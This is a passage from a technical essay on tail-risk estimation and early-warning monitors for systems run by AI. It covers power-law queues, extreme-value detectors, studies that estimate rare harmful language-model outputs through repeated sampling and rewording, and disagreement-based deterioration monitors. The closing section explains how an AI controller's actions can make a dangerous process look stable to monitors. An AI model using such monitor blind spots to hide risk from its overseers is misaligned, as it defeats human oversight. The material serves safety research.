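4. In the long run the distribution stays the same from step to step, so the factor a^κ must average 1.

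The index is therefore the positive κ for which E[a^κ] = 1, where E stands for the average. If ln a has a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², this average is exp(κm + κ²s²/2), which gives

κ = −2m/s².

With a variance of 0.1, moving the mean from −0.15 to −0.05 lowers the index from 3 to 1. The table assumes ten outside tasks per step.

| | Mean of ln a = −0.15 | Mean of ln a = −0.05 |
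| --- | --- | --- |
| Median multiplier | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Average multiplier | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Tail index | 3 | 1 |
| Median queue | about 80 | about 290 |
| Length exceeded in one step out of 1,000 | about 1,050 | about 200,000 |
| Long-run mean | 105 | infinite |

The median multiplier is still below 1 after the change, and the median queue is less than four times as long. But the queue that occurs once in a thousand steps is almost 200 times as long. The mean queue in a real record would tend to grow by 460 tasks with each tenfold increase in the record's length.

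The tail can become heavier even if the typical queue doesn't grow. When the multiplier swings between 0.4 and 1.4 instead of staying at 0.9, most queues become shorter, but the tail index is about 1.7, so the variance is infinite.

*Speculation and Power Law* (2016), which applies Kesten's theorem to stock returns, emphasises that the tail depends only on the multiplier, provided that the multiplier sometimes exceeds 1. The queue will have a heavy tail even if outside tasks arrive very evenly. However, if the outside batches have a heavier tail than the multiplier would produce, the queue has the same tail index as the batches, according to *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015). Engineers who find a heavy tail therefore need to check whether the large surges arrived from outside or grew inside the fleet.

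Successive multipliers are unlikely to be independent in a real fleet, since a difficult job may take many steps. *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015) reports that the theorem still holds when the multiplier takes a finite number of values and each value depends only on the previous one. Such persistence can make the tail much heavier. If the logarithms of successive multipliers have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the variance of their sum over a long stretch is about three times what it would be if they were independent. This would lower the index in the table's first column from 3 to 1 without any change in the distribution of individual multipliers.

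If the software logs which tasks came from outside, an engineer can calculate the multiplier at every step instead of waiting for extremes. The shift from −0.15 to −0.05 is about a third of a standard deviation of ln a. A CUSUM chart would take about 180 steps to detect it, according to the standard formula, if false alarms occur once every 10,000 steps on average. When nobody can observe the multipliers, as with share prices, the extremes are the only evidence.

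### Estimating the tail from a few extremes

The *Hill estimator*, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, uses only the largest values in a record. It takes the k values above a threshold u, averages the logarithms of their ratios to u, and inverts the result:

κ ≈ k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

Suppose five queues in a 1,000-step record exceeded 400 tasks, with lengths of 450, 500, 600, 800 and 1,200. The logarithms of their ratios to 400 are 0.12, 0.22, 0.41, 0.69 and 1.10, which sum to 2.54. The estimated index is 5/2.54, or about 2.

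The standard error is about κ/√k, here 0.9. An index of 2 implies that the queue exceeds 4,000 tasks once every 20,000 steps. If the index were one standard error lower, this would happen about every 2,500 steps, and if it were one standard error higher, about every 140,000. If the longest queue had been 4,800 instead of 1,200, the estimate would have been 1.3. A single value can thus move the estimate from 2, the border between finite and infinite variance, to well inside the infinite-variance range.

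Even a count of five extremes may overstate the evidence about the tail. *Large deviations for solutions to stochastic recurrence equations under Kesten's condition* (2013) points out that extremes in such processes come in clusters. If the five long queues occurred in successive steps, they were one surge, and the record contains little more than one observation of the tail.

The threshold is also hard to choose, because a low one includes ordinary values that don't follow the power law and a high one leaves too few values. The estimator returns a number even when there is no power law. It gives about 5.5 for the top 1% of values from an exponential distribution, whose tail has no finite index.

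*Peaks over threshold* is a more flexible method. For a wide range of distributions, the amount y by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). If ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit.

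The five excesses in the example are 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. A power law with ξ = 0.5 and β = 200 fits them reasonably well, and so does an exponential tail with β = 310. The data are about 1.5 times as probable under the exponential tail as under the power law, which is too small a difference to choose between them. Yet the power law predicts a queue above 4,000 once in 20,000 steps, while the exponential tail predicts one once in about 22 million steps.

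Distinguishing a tail index of 3 from an exponential tail by two standard errors takes about 64 independent extremes. If only one value in a hundred exceeds the threshold, collecting that many takes at least 6,400 steps, and more if the extremes cluster.

### SPOT and other streaming detectors

In 2017 Alban Siffer and colleagues turned peaks over threshold into a detector for continuous data called SPOT. The user chooses a probability q, such as one in 10,000, and SPOT estimates the level z that a normal value should exceed with that probability:

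z = u + (β/ξ)·[(q·n/N)^(−ξ) − 1],

where n is the number of values so far and N is the number above the threshold u. After fitting ξ and β to an initial record, SPOT treats each new value in one of three ways:

- A value above z raises an alarm and stays out of the fit.
- A value between u and z joins the extremes, and SPOT updates ξ, β and z.
- A value below u only increases n.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 queues exceed 300 tasks, and that a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the excesses has shape ξ = 1/3 and scale β = 100. The level z that a queue should exceed with probability q = 0.0001 is then about 1,750 tasks. With only 200 extremes, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, and changing ξ by that amount in either direction moves z to about 1,400 or 2,300. The level needed to achieve the chosen probability is therefore uncertain.

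The same paper included a version that subtracts a moving average to cope with drift. FluxEV (2021) replaced the slow fitting step with a faster calculation. Several neural anomaly detectors, including OmniAnomaly (2019) and TranAD (2022), set their alarm levels by applying peaks over threshold to their own error scores, whose distribution is not known in advance.

SPOT flags unusual values rather than changes in the tail. If the tail becomes heavier gradually, many of the new extremes fall between u and the alarm level z, so they join the fit and raise z. A tail explosion could therefore make SPOT less sensitive as the danger grows.

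A CUSUM on the extremes avoids this because its idea of normal stays fixed. For a power-law tail that changes from index 3 to index 1, the evidence from each value x above the threshold is

ℓ(x) = 2·ln(x/u) − ln 3.

This averages −0.43 before the change and +0.90 after it. If the extremes are independent and the false alarm rate is one per 100 extremes, the detector needs about five extremes after the change to detect it. The engineer must still give the CUSUM an estimate of the old index, which has all the uncertainty described above.

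### Do the largest events have their own causes?

If all surges in a queue follow one power law, the largest begin in the same way as the small ones. Didier Sornette, whose group developed the log-periodic forecasts of market crashes, argues that many of the largest events are instead *dragon kings*. These are too large for the power law that fits the rest, and they have a separate cause, such as a feedback loop or a bifurcation. He considers them partly predictable because that cause may produce signs beforehand.

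Researchers have classified the largest releases of radiation in nuclear accidents, some stock market falls and the dominant cities of some countries as dragon kings. The usual test takes logarithms of the data, which turn a power-law tail into an exponential one, and checks whether the largest values are too large to fit that exponential. Under a power law with tail index κ, the largest value exceeds the second largest by a factor of r or more with probability r^(−κ). A factor of six or more has a probability of about 0.5% if κ is 3, but 17% if κ is 1.

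The verdict therefore depends on an index that is hard to estimate. In the earlier example of five long queues, the longest had 4,800 tasks and the next had 800. If an engineer estimates the index from the other four queues, leaving out the longest, it is 2.8 and the sixfold gap has a probability of 0.7%, which looks like strong evidence of a separate cause. Including the longest queue lowers the index to 1.3 and raises the probability to about 10%. An exact test that allows for the uncertainty in the index gives 9%. Even that overstates the evidence for a dragon king if someone picked this record because of its surge.

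An outlier with its own cause may still be unpredictable. The 2010 flash crash appears on lists of dragon kings and involved a real feedback loop, but neither VPIN nor the log-periodic forecasts provide good evidence that such causes produce usable warning signs.

Some warning is still possible under a single power law. In the queue with a random multiplier, a surge of 5,000 tasks usually grows out of a smaller one, which the operator can see. An alarm at 500 tasks would catch most of the large surges, but it would also raise many false alarms. Of the surges that reach 500, at most about one in a thousand goes on to 5,000 if the power law's index is 3, and at most about one in ten if the index is 1.

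The case for separate causes is strongest when engineers know the mechanism. A server with retries behaves differently once its queue passes about 100 requests, because clients then start resending their requests. A tail fitted only to shorter queues does not account for this feedback, so it would underestimate the largest backlogs.

### Bifurcations and the size of the damage

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect such a threshold with the tail of the resulting damage. In the paper's model, a condition of an AI system, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. The system stays in a safe state, with zero damage, unless this condition exceeds a critical value. It then jumps to a distant state, and the damage depends on how far it jumps. The theorem equates the probability of damage above y with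 the probability that the condition exceeds its critical value by at least a margin η(y). It assumes that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows, which makes limiting the chance of a crossing equivalent to limiting the chance of extreme damage.

Taken literally, this assumption is very strong. If the margin shrinks to zero, the probability of damage above any level y approaches the probability of a crossing, so practically every crossing would cause unlimited damage.

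Perrier's own example, a fold, behaves differently. Near a fold, the distance to the new state is proportional to the square root of the excess over the critical value, so greater damage requires a larger excess. The tail of the damage distribution then depends on how the excess is distributed. If damage equals the square root of the excess and the excess has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability of damage above y is e^(−y²), an unusually light tail. If the excess instead follows a power law with index 3, the damage follows one with index 6. A bifurcation can therefore cause an abrupt jump without making the damage heavy-tailed.

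If damage occurs only after a condition crosses its critical value, large damage cannot be more probable than that crossing. This upper limit is useful if engineers can identify the condition and its critical value. Perrier offers no data from an AI system and leaves open what the condition would represent.

### Extrapolating rare failures of AI models

An AI model can also fail too rarely for ordinary tests to reveal the failure. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, a test with 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a model that handles a million queries a day will produce one a day on average. This rate determines how often such failures disturb a fleet of agents, but not how large each failure is.

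Asking a model the same question many times can reveal harmful answers that asking once would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

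In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, measured the probability p that each query elicits a harmful output and extrapolated to larger numbers of queries. They converted each p to the score −ln(−ln p), then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 succeeds 0.01% of the time and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. If p is the probability of success, −ln p has halved from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will succeed 10% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 32% of the time.

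The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

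These results have the same weakness as the Hill estimator, because they depend on only ten extreme values. In most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less work than collecting every possible harmful answer. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

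Small changes in wording make that last assumption risky. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. Estimates as small as the first are very uncertain, but the estimates for many other requests also shifted by several powers of ten. Forecasts for unseen requests were still accurate when those requests came from the same pool of rewordings, but this is a milder test than forecasting for new users with new aims.

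The researchers estimated the probabilities by *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, and its results depend on another AI model correctly judging which answers are harmful.

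Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of failure from the model's internal structure, without finding any such input. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active in 1% of cases. The probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but 1% if they always become active together, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related. At the time, the centre's methods had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

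*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how often a small language model will choose a particular rare word or word fragment. Importance sampling likewise did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, the comparison corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the methods on the same benchmark without this correction. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities.

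Parulekar and Liu also tried *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into stages. If one in ten of the samples that reach each of eight stages passes it, the event has a probability of one in 100 million, though passing any single stage isn't rare. Splitting matched or beat the other methods when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method that overestimates did best when underestimates counted much more. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion samples per input type, so the reference value for a one-in-a-billion event is based on only about four occurrences.

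Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) have since given the centre's approach its clearest success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculated how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, without running any samples through the network. With computing power equivalent to about 5,700 samples, the method's typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million, which that many samples would almost always miss. However, the networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs, and the method has no comparable guarantee for trained networks.

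## Disagreement between predictors as a warning

Suppose one model of the task queue has a multiplier of 0.95 and another has 1.05. Starting from 100 tasks and ignoring new tasks from outside, they predict 95 and 105 tasks after one step, but 60 and 163 after ten. Both models could fit the same record, because after 40 measurements the standard error of a multiplier near 0.95 is about 0.05. The gap at ten steps shows that the record isn't enough to tell whether the queue is shrinking or growing out of control.

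The same uncertainty matters much less in a queue that recovers quickly. Models with multipliers of 0.5 and 0.6 predict 50 and 60 tasks one step ahead, but both predict less than one task ten steps ahead. If the gap between two such forecasts keeps widening with each step ahead, at least one of the models has a multiplier of 1 or more.

### Why forecasts differ

Forecasts can differ because the models had too little data, because small errors in the starting state grow, or because random events affect the outcome. An engineer can isolate each cause by varying one thing at a time.

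| Cause | How to isolate it | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of data | several models, same starting state | more data from similar situations |
| Sensitivity to the starting state | one model, slightly different starting states | more precise measurements |
| Noise | one model, same starting state, different random events | nothing, unless the events become predictable |

Of the causes of disagreement, lack of data is the one that suggests unfamiliar conditions. A system that engineers understand perfectly can still be highly sensitive to its starting state, and measuring that state more precisely helps only a little. If errors double at every step, measuring ten times as precisely extends a useful forecast by just over three steps. Noise is often harmless, since even healthy queues fluctuate.

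When each model predicts both an average and a variance, the total variance is the sum of the noise variance, averaged over the models, and the variance between their predicted averages, which measures disagreement. Suppose noise adds a standard deviation of 5 tasks at every step. One step ahead, the forecasts of 95 and 105 each lie 5 tasks from their midpoint, so noise and disagreement both contribute a variance of 25. Ten steps ahead, noise contributes about 280 and disagreement about 2,650, or 90% of the total. A monitor that tracked only the total could not distinguish a noisier system from an unfamiliar one.

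The usual way to get several forecasts from neural networks is a *deep ensemble*, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It consists of several copies of the same network, often five, each trained from different random starting weights. Training pulls the copies toward similar forecasts where data is plentiful, but where data is sparse, the differences caused by their starting weights remain.

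### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derive an exact relation between disagreement and error. Let fᵢ be the forecast of model i, f̄ the average forecast and y the value that actually occurs. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual models minus the spread of their forecasts around the average, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the *ambiguity*. Each model's error is the sum of its deviation from the average forecast, (fᵢ − f̄), and the error of the average forecast, (f̄ − y). Squaring this sum gives the squares of both parts and a cross term, 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y). The deviations add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes when we average over the models.

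Suppose the queue in the example reaches 150 tasks. The forecasts of 60 and 163 miss by 90 and 13, so their mean squared error is 4,134.5. Each forecast is 51.5 from their average of 111.5, so the spread is 2,652.25. The mean squared error exceeds the spread by 1,482.25, which is the square of the average forecast's error of 38.5.

A square can't be negative, so the models' mean squared error is never smaller than their spread. The operators therefore know, before they know y, that the two forecasts' root-mean-square error will be at least 51.5 tasks. The average forecast has no such minimum error, since the queue might reach exactly 111.5.

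The spread sets no upper limit on the error. If two models predict 60 and 66 tasks and the queue reaches 400, the forecasts differ by only 6 tasks, but their average misses by 337. Large disagreement proves that at least some of the models are wrong, but models can also agree and all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that strongly biased networks compute nearly the same function, so they agree even outside their training data.

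*Combining Predictors* shows that the formula works for only one family of error measures, which includes squared error. Majority votes among classifiers have no equally simple formula, but disagreement between the classifiers can still be useful.

Krogh and Vedelsby tried the idea on five small networks that learned a square wave from 200 random examples, with each network leaving out 40 of them. Spread and error rose and fell together, closely but not perfectly. In another test, they chose each new training example by taking the one with the largest spread among 800 random candidates. The networks then learned the wave with fewer errors than networks trained on random examples. The operators of an agent fleet could similarly find the workloads on which their models disagree most and simulate them before the fleet meets them.

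### From disagreement to danger

Using disagreement as a hazard alarm requires three premises:

1. Models agree in situations for which they have data.
2. They disagree in other situations.
3. A hazard takes the system into those other situations.

Predictors can disagree even when there is no hazard, because the data are sparse or noisy or because the system is sensitive to its starting state. For example, models may disagree every Monday morning even though nothing dangerous happens then. An engineer can account for this by comparing the disagreement with its usual level in similar situations, if the record contains enough of them.

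The second premise fails when the models make the same mistakes, which can happen if they share training data, have similar architectures or read the same faulty sensor. Suppose that five models each have a typical error of 100 tasks, that their errors average zero over many forecasts, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Typical spread | Typical error of the average forecast |
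| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89 tasks | 45 tasks |
| 0.5 | 63 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

As the correlation rises, the spread shrinks while the average forecast gets worse. Adding models doesn't solve this. At a correlation of 0.9, even a thousand models have a spread of only about 32 tasks, and their average forecast is still off by about 95.

More varied models are a partial remedy. Krogh and Vedelsby suggest mixing types of model and training them on different parts of the data. But if no queue in the record has ever exceeded 60 tasks, a neural network, a straight line and a decision tree may all miss a threshold at 100. A model whose equations include the clients' 9-second limit and their retries would disagree with the other three, because it contains information that the record lacks. It would be more useful to the monitor than several more models fitted to the same record.

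The third premise fails when the danger arises under conditions that the models' data already cover. Suppose the queue's multiplier changes from 0.9 to 1.1 while 60 tasks are waiting. Models fitted to the old record all predict about 54 tasks for the next step, but the queue grows to 66. The models agree because the old record includes queues of about 60 tasks, even though the multiplier has since changed.

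*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) shows this limit in fraud detection, where a bank may not learn which payments were fraudulent for weeks. The experiment used about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that didn't require knowing which transactions were fraudulent detected every change in the transactions' recorded features, but missed the changes in which the features looked the same and different transactions were fraudulent. Disagreement between predictors misses such changes too, because it depends only on the inputs the models receive.

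In a queue or a plasma, the actual outcome arrives one step after the forecast. An operator can therefore run a change-point test on the forecast errors, alongside the disagreement monitor, to detect the altered multiplier. In fraud detection, the outcomes are known later, so the operator can't compute the errors right away.

New conditions can also be safe. The first December rush may take the models beyond their data without endangering the system. An alarm based on disagreement then correctly indicates that the models lack relevant data, but the operators still have to find out whether there is any danger.

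### Predicting regime changes in Lorenz's model

Forecasts from a single, exactly correct model can also diverge before a regime change. The standard demonstration uses a set of equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. According to Lewis, Lorenz had already found that slight errors in the starting state make long-range forecasts impossible, and he was looking for a simpler and more convincing example. He found it in a model of fluid heated from below:

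dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)·z.

The state circles one of two centres, one with positive x and one with negative x, and switches between them at irregular intervals. Each centre corresponds to a regime. The equations contain no noise and never change, so no slowly worsening condition causes the switches.

In 2004 Erin Evans and colleagues, including several other undergraduates, reported that these regime changes are predictable. They used *breeding*, a technique that US weather forecasters had developed to find the errors that grow fastest. Kalnay, Peña and colleagues, in *Breeding and predictability in coupled Lorenz models*, describe the procedure:

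1. Run the model from the current state.
2. Run it again from a slightly displaced state.
3. After eight time steps, measure how much the difference between the two runs has grown.
4. Shrink the difference to its original size, add it to the first run and repeat.

Rapid growth during one orbit around a centre is a warning that the regime will end with the next orbit. The next regime will probably be short if growth exceeds the limit for only one or two readings, and long if it does so for many.

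Lynch, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Breeding vectors in the phase space reconstructed from time series data*, tested the alarm on 1,065 orbits, with a threshold of growth by a factor of about 1.7 in eight steps. The alarm preceded 374 of the 454 regime changes, or 82%. It also preceded 38 of the 611 orbits without a change, a false alarm rate of 6.2% (their table gives 5.2%, which doesn't match their counts). The rule was right for 89% of orbits, compared with 57% for always predicting that the regime would continue.

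Lynch and colleagues also tried the method without the equations, using only a record of x. Three values of x, taken seven time steps apart, replaced the full state. The method searched 80,000 recorded points for an earlier state close to the present one and measured how fast the two histories separated, instead of running a model twice. It predicted 84% of the changes but doubled the false alarms, to 12.6% of the orbits without a change. They had also modified the rule to exclude a group of misleading alarms, so the result may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

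An alarm triggered by large values of x alone did equally well. Lynch and colleagues still prefer breeding because it doesn't require knowing which variable to watch, but this test can't confirm that advantage. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the record contained no measurement errors and a regime change occurred in more than four out of ten orbits. If changes occurred in one orbit out of a hundred and the alarm had the same error rates, about seven out of eight alarms would be false.

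Breeding detects sensitivity to the starting state, so it can work in conditions similar to the training data, where well-trained models agree. This covers part of the gap in the third premise. It can't detect a change in the system's equations unless someone updates the model or, if breeding uses recorded data, replaces the old data.

### Spread and skill in weather forecasts

Weather services have run ensembles every day since the early 1990s, mostly by starting one model from many slightly different states. Forecasters call the relation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error the *spread–skill relation*. In a well-designed ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so if the ensemble is large, the mean squared error of its average forecast should equal its mean variance.

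This equality holds only over many days. Suppose the ensemble is perfect, so each day's error is a random draw from a bell curve as wide as that day's spread. On a day with a spread of 3 degrees, the error can be close to zero by chance. If the spread varies by about 20% from day to day, its correlation with the size of the error is only about 0.25. If it varies by about 50%, the correlation is about 0.53. The correlation can't exceed 0.8, however much the spread varies.

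A low correlation is therefore weak evidence against an ensemble. A fairer test is to collect all the days with a spread near 2 degrees, check whether their root-mean-square error is about 2 degrees, and then do the same for days near 3 degrees. Operators of an AI-controlled system could apply this test to their own forecasts if they have enough records at each level of spread. They will usually have the fewest records at the levels that matter most for hazards.

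Weather ensembles have often been too narrow, especially for conditions near the ground. If the typical spread is 1 degree and the typical error is 1.5 degrees, more than half of the squared error comes from something that the ensemble doesn't vary. Some of it may come from the model itself, because every member shares the model's faults. Forecasters therefore add random changes to the model's physics or combine models from several weather services, which makes the members' errors less alike.

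The size of the initial disturbance also matters. Kalnay and colleagues describe experiments with disturbances to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up. Disturbances of 1 to 10 metres grew at a rate of about 1.5 a day and represented large weather systems. Disturbances of 1 centimetre grew at more than 5 a day, but they mainly reflected tropical convection, which soon stops growing and has little bearing on the forecast for the coming days. Similarly, in a fleet of agents, moving a single task might reveal only routine competition among workers, while adding a hundred tasks would show whether the queue can recover from a surge.

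### D3M and classifiers without outcomes

A company that uses an AI model to classify patients or images may not learn the right answers for months. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a monitor called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) for this case. It is meant to raise an alarm when new inputs make the model less accurate, but not when they are merely different. It works in three steps:

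1. *Train.* The last layer of the network learns a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single answer. Sampling from it gives many alternative classifiers at little cost.
2. *Calibrate.* For batches of familiar inputs, D3M finds the alternative that contradicts the main model most often and records its share of contradictions.
3. *Deploy.* D3M does the same for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the largest share of contradictions is higher than in, for example, 90% of the familiar batches.

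Suppose that in 90% of familiar batches of 20 patients, the alternative classifier that disagrees most with the main model does so on at most four patients. Seven disagreements in a new batch would trigger the alarm. If the new patients are older but every plausible classifier still gives them the same diagnoses, there is no alarm.

The tests used data from heart patients at different hospitals, newly collected photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The main model was known to do worse on all three, so each figure is the share of real deteriorations detected. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the original training data because it retrains networks during operation to disagree with the main model.

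| Test data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Deep ensembles, 10 | Deep ensembles, 50 | Detectron, 10 | Detectron, 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart patients | 38% | 69% | 13% | 64% | 24% | 82% |
| Photographs | 40% | 74% | 33% | 68% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 14% | 82% | 97% | 96% |

In batches of ten inputs, D3M detected many more changes in the medical data than deep ensembles did. In batches of 50, the gap was small for heart patients and photographs. D3M and Detectron each did better in three of their six comparisons, so D3M's main advantage over Detectron is that it needs neither the training data nor retraining. A test that checks only whether the inputs have changed detected 98% of the changes in batches of 50 heart patients, but 4% in batches of 50 photographs.

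D3M's results also varied between training runs: for batches of 20 heart patients, the average detection rate over ten runs was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. An operator usually trains a monitor once and can't tell whether that run was a good one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and report that D3M needs careful tuning. One setting, which controls how varied the alternatives are, can produce perfect detection along with constant false alarms.

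The test on hospital records comes closer to everyday use. Nguyen and colleagues trained the main model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on later records, six months at a time. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on data with a growing share of patients of other ages. Its accuracy fell, and both D3M and the competing methods detected the change.

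These results don't carry over directly to a process under continuous control. D3M's calibration treats the inputs in a batch as independent, so the autocorrelation of a slow queue would cause extra false alarms, as it does with CUSUM. Calibrating on unbroken stretches of the healthy record would reduce these false alarms.

### Forecasters trained on many time series

*Time-series foundation models* are neural networks that learn from large collections of records in many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. An operator could run several of them on a new fleet, which has little data of its own, and watch for disagreement. Little or no published work seems to test whether such disagreement warns of regime changes. The models may have learned from many of the same public records, which would tend to correlate their errors.

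More is known about *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated uncertainty matches its errors, though *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as still only partly understood for these models. A 90% prediction interval should contain the actual value about 90% of the time. But a model can meet this standard by covering 95% of values on nine ordinary days out of ten and only 45% on the tenth. If the tenth day is the dangerous one, good average calibration gives little protection. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) applies Bayesian methods to the related problem of recognising unfamiliar series.

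### Disagreement between world models

The test closest to AI control concerns *latent world models*, which compress what a machine observes into a list of numbers and predict how the machine's actions will change them. A planner can try out actions in the model before choosing one. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied five versions of one model, PreJEPA, on a simulated running robot. The versions had different random starting weights but received image features from the same pretrained network.

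Vakalis measured how well disagreement ranked the forecasts by error, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.678 for actions like those of a controller trained for the task. For random actions it was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became less familiar.

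Disagreement thus stopped ranking errors in the conditions where the hazard argument relies on it. But the figure of 0.027 describes only the ranking among random actions. Disagreement could still be higher for random actions as a group than for familiar ones. That difference might be enough for an alarm, but it would not help a planner choose the safest of several unfamiliar actions.

All five versions also underestimated how much the robot's actions would change its speed. Their forecasts explained at most about 6% of the variation in these effects, whereas the same measurement applied to the real outcomes explained about 39%. Different random starting weights did not make the models different enough to prevent this, and an operator could not have found the shared part of the error by comparing the models.

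In two other types of world model, with three training runs each, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.776 and 0.417. Distance from the training data, another possible warning sign, correlated less strongly with error, at 0.521 and 0.140. Combining it with disagreement had slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA, but the same formula slightly worsened it for both other types. Engineers therefore have to retest a combination that works for one model before using it on another. All these correlations come from a single simulated robot.

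Vakalis also found that PreJEPA's forecasts drifted toward situations from the training data while the simulated robot went elsewhere. If every model's forecast drifts this way, the forecasts can move closer together as they get worse. Vakalis cites a 2026 study by Berger and colleagues in which disagreement fell while the physical error grew in another kind of world model, but doesn't claim that the drift explains the results for PreJEPA.

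For example, models that have seen only queues of about 30 tasks might all predict that a queue of 200 will return to 30. Their forecasts would differ most in the first few steps and then converge, so an operator who checked only the tenth step would see near-perfect agreement. Restarting the forecasts from each new measurement limits this drift toward 30, and comparing them at several horizons makes the drift easier to notice. Operators also need longer forecasts, because the models with multipliers of 0.95 and 1.05 differ by only ten tasks after one step.

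## What changes when an AI is in the loop

The methods described so far treat a record as evidence about a process. When an AI controls the process, the record reflects both the process and the controller. A good controller can make a queue that would otherwise grow out of control look like one that is stable on its own. The AI can also be the source of a change, because its behaviour may shift during training or a conversation.

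### How a controller hides danger

Suppose that an AI manager keeps a fleet's queue near a target length. Let d(t) be the deviation from the target, and let u(t) be the number of tasks the manager removes beyond its routine work (or adds, when the queue is short). Left alone, each deviation would grow or shrink by the factor a, so

d(t+1) = a·d(t) − u(t) + noise.

If the manager always chooses u(t) = (a − 0.5)·d(t), what remains is

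d(t+1) = 0.5·d(t) + noise.

The lag-1 autocorrelation is then 0.5 and the variance is constant, whatever the value of a. A monitor for critical slowing down would detect no trend, even as a drifted past 1.

Now suppose the manager can remove at most 10 extra tasks per step. Even when the manager removes all 10, a surge keeps growing if a·d − 10 > d, or equivalently d > 10/(a−1). The table assumes noise with a standard deviation of 2 tasks.

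| Uncontrolled multiplier a | Autocorrelation of the queue | Typical effort per step | Surge beyond which full effort fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 tasks | none |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 100 tasks |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 20 |

When a batch of 60 tasks arrives by accident at a = 1.1, the manager works at its limit and reduces the surge to about 14 tasks in eight steps. At a = 1.2, the same surge grows to about 93 tasks in eight steps, and the queue never recovers. Before the batch arrived, the two queues had the same average, variance and autocorrelation.

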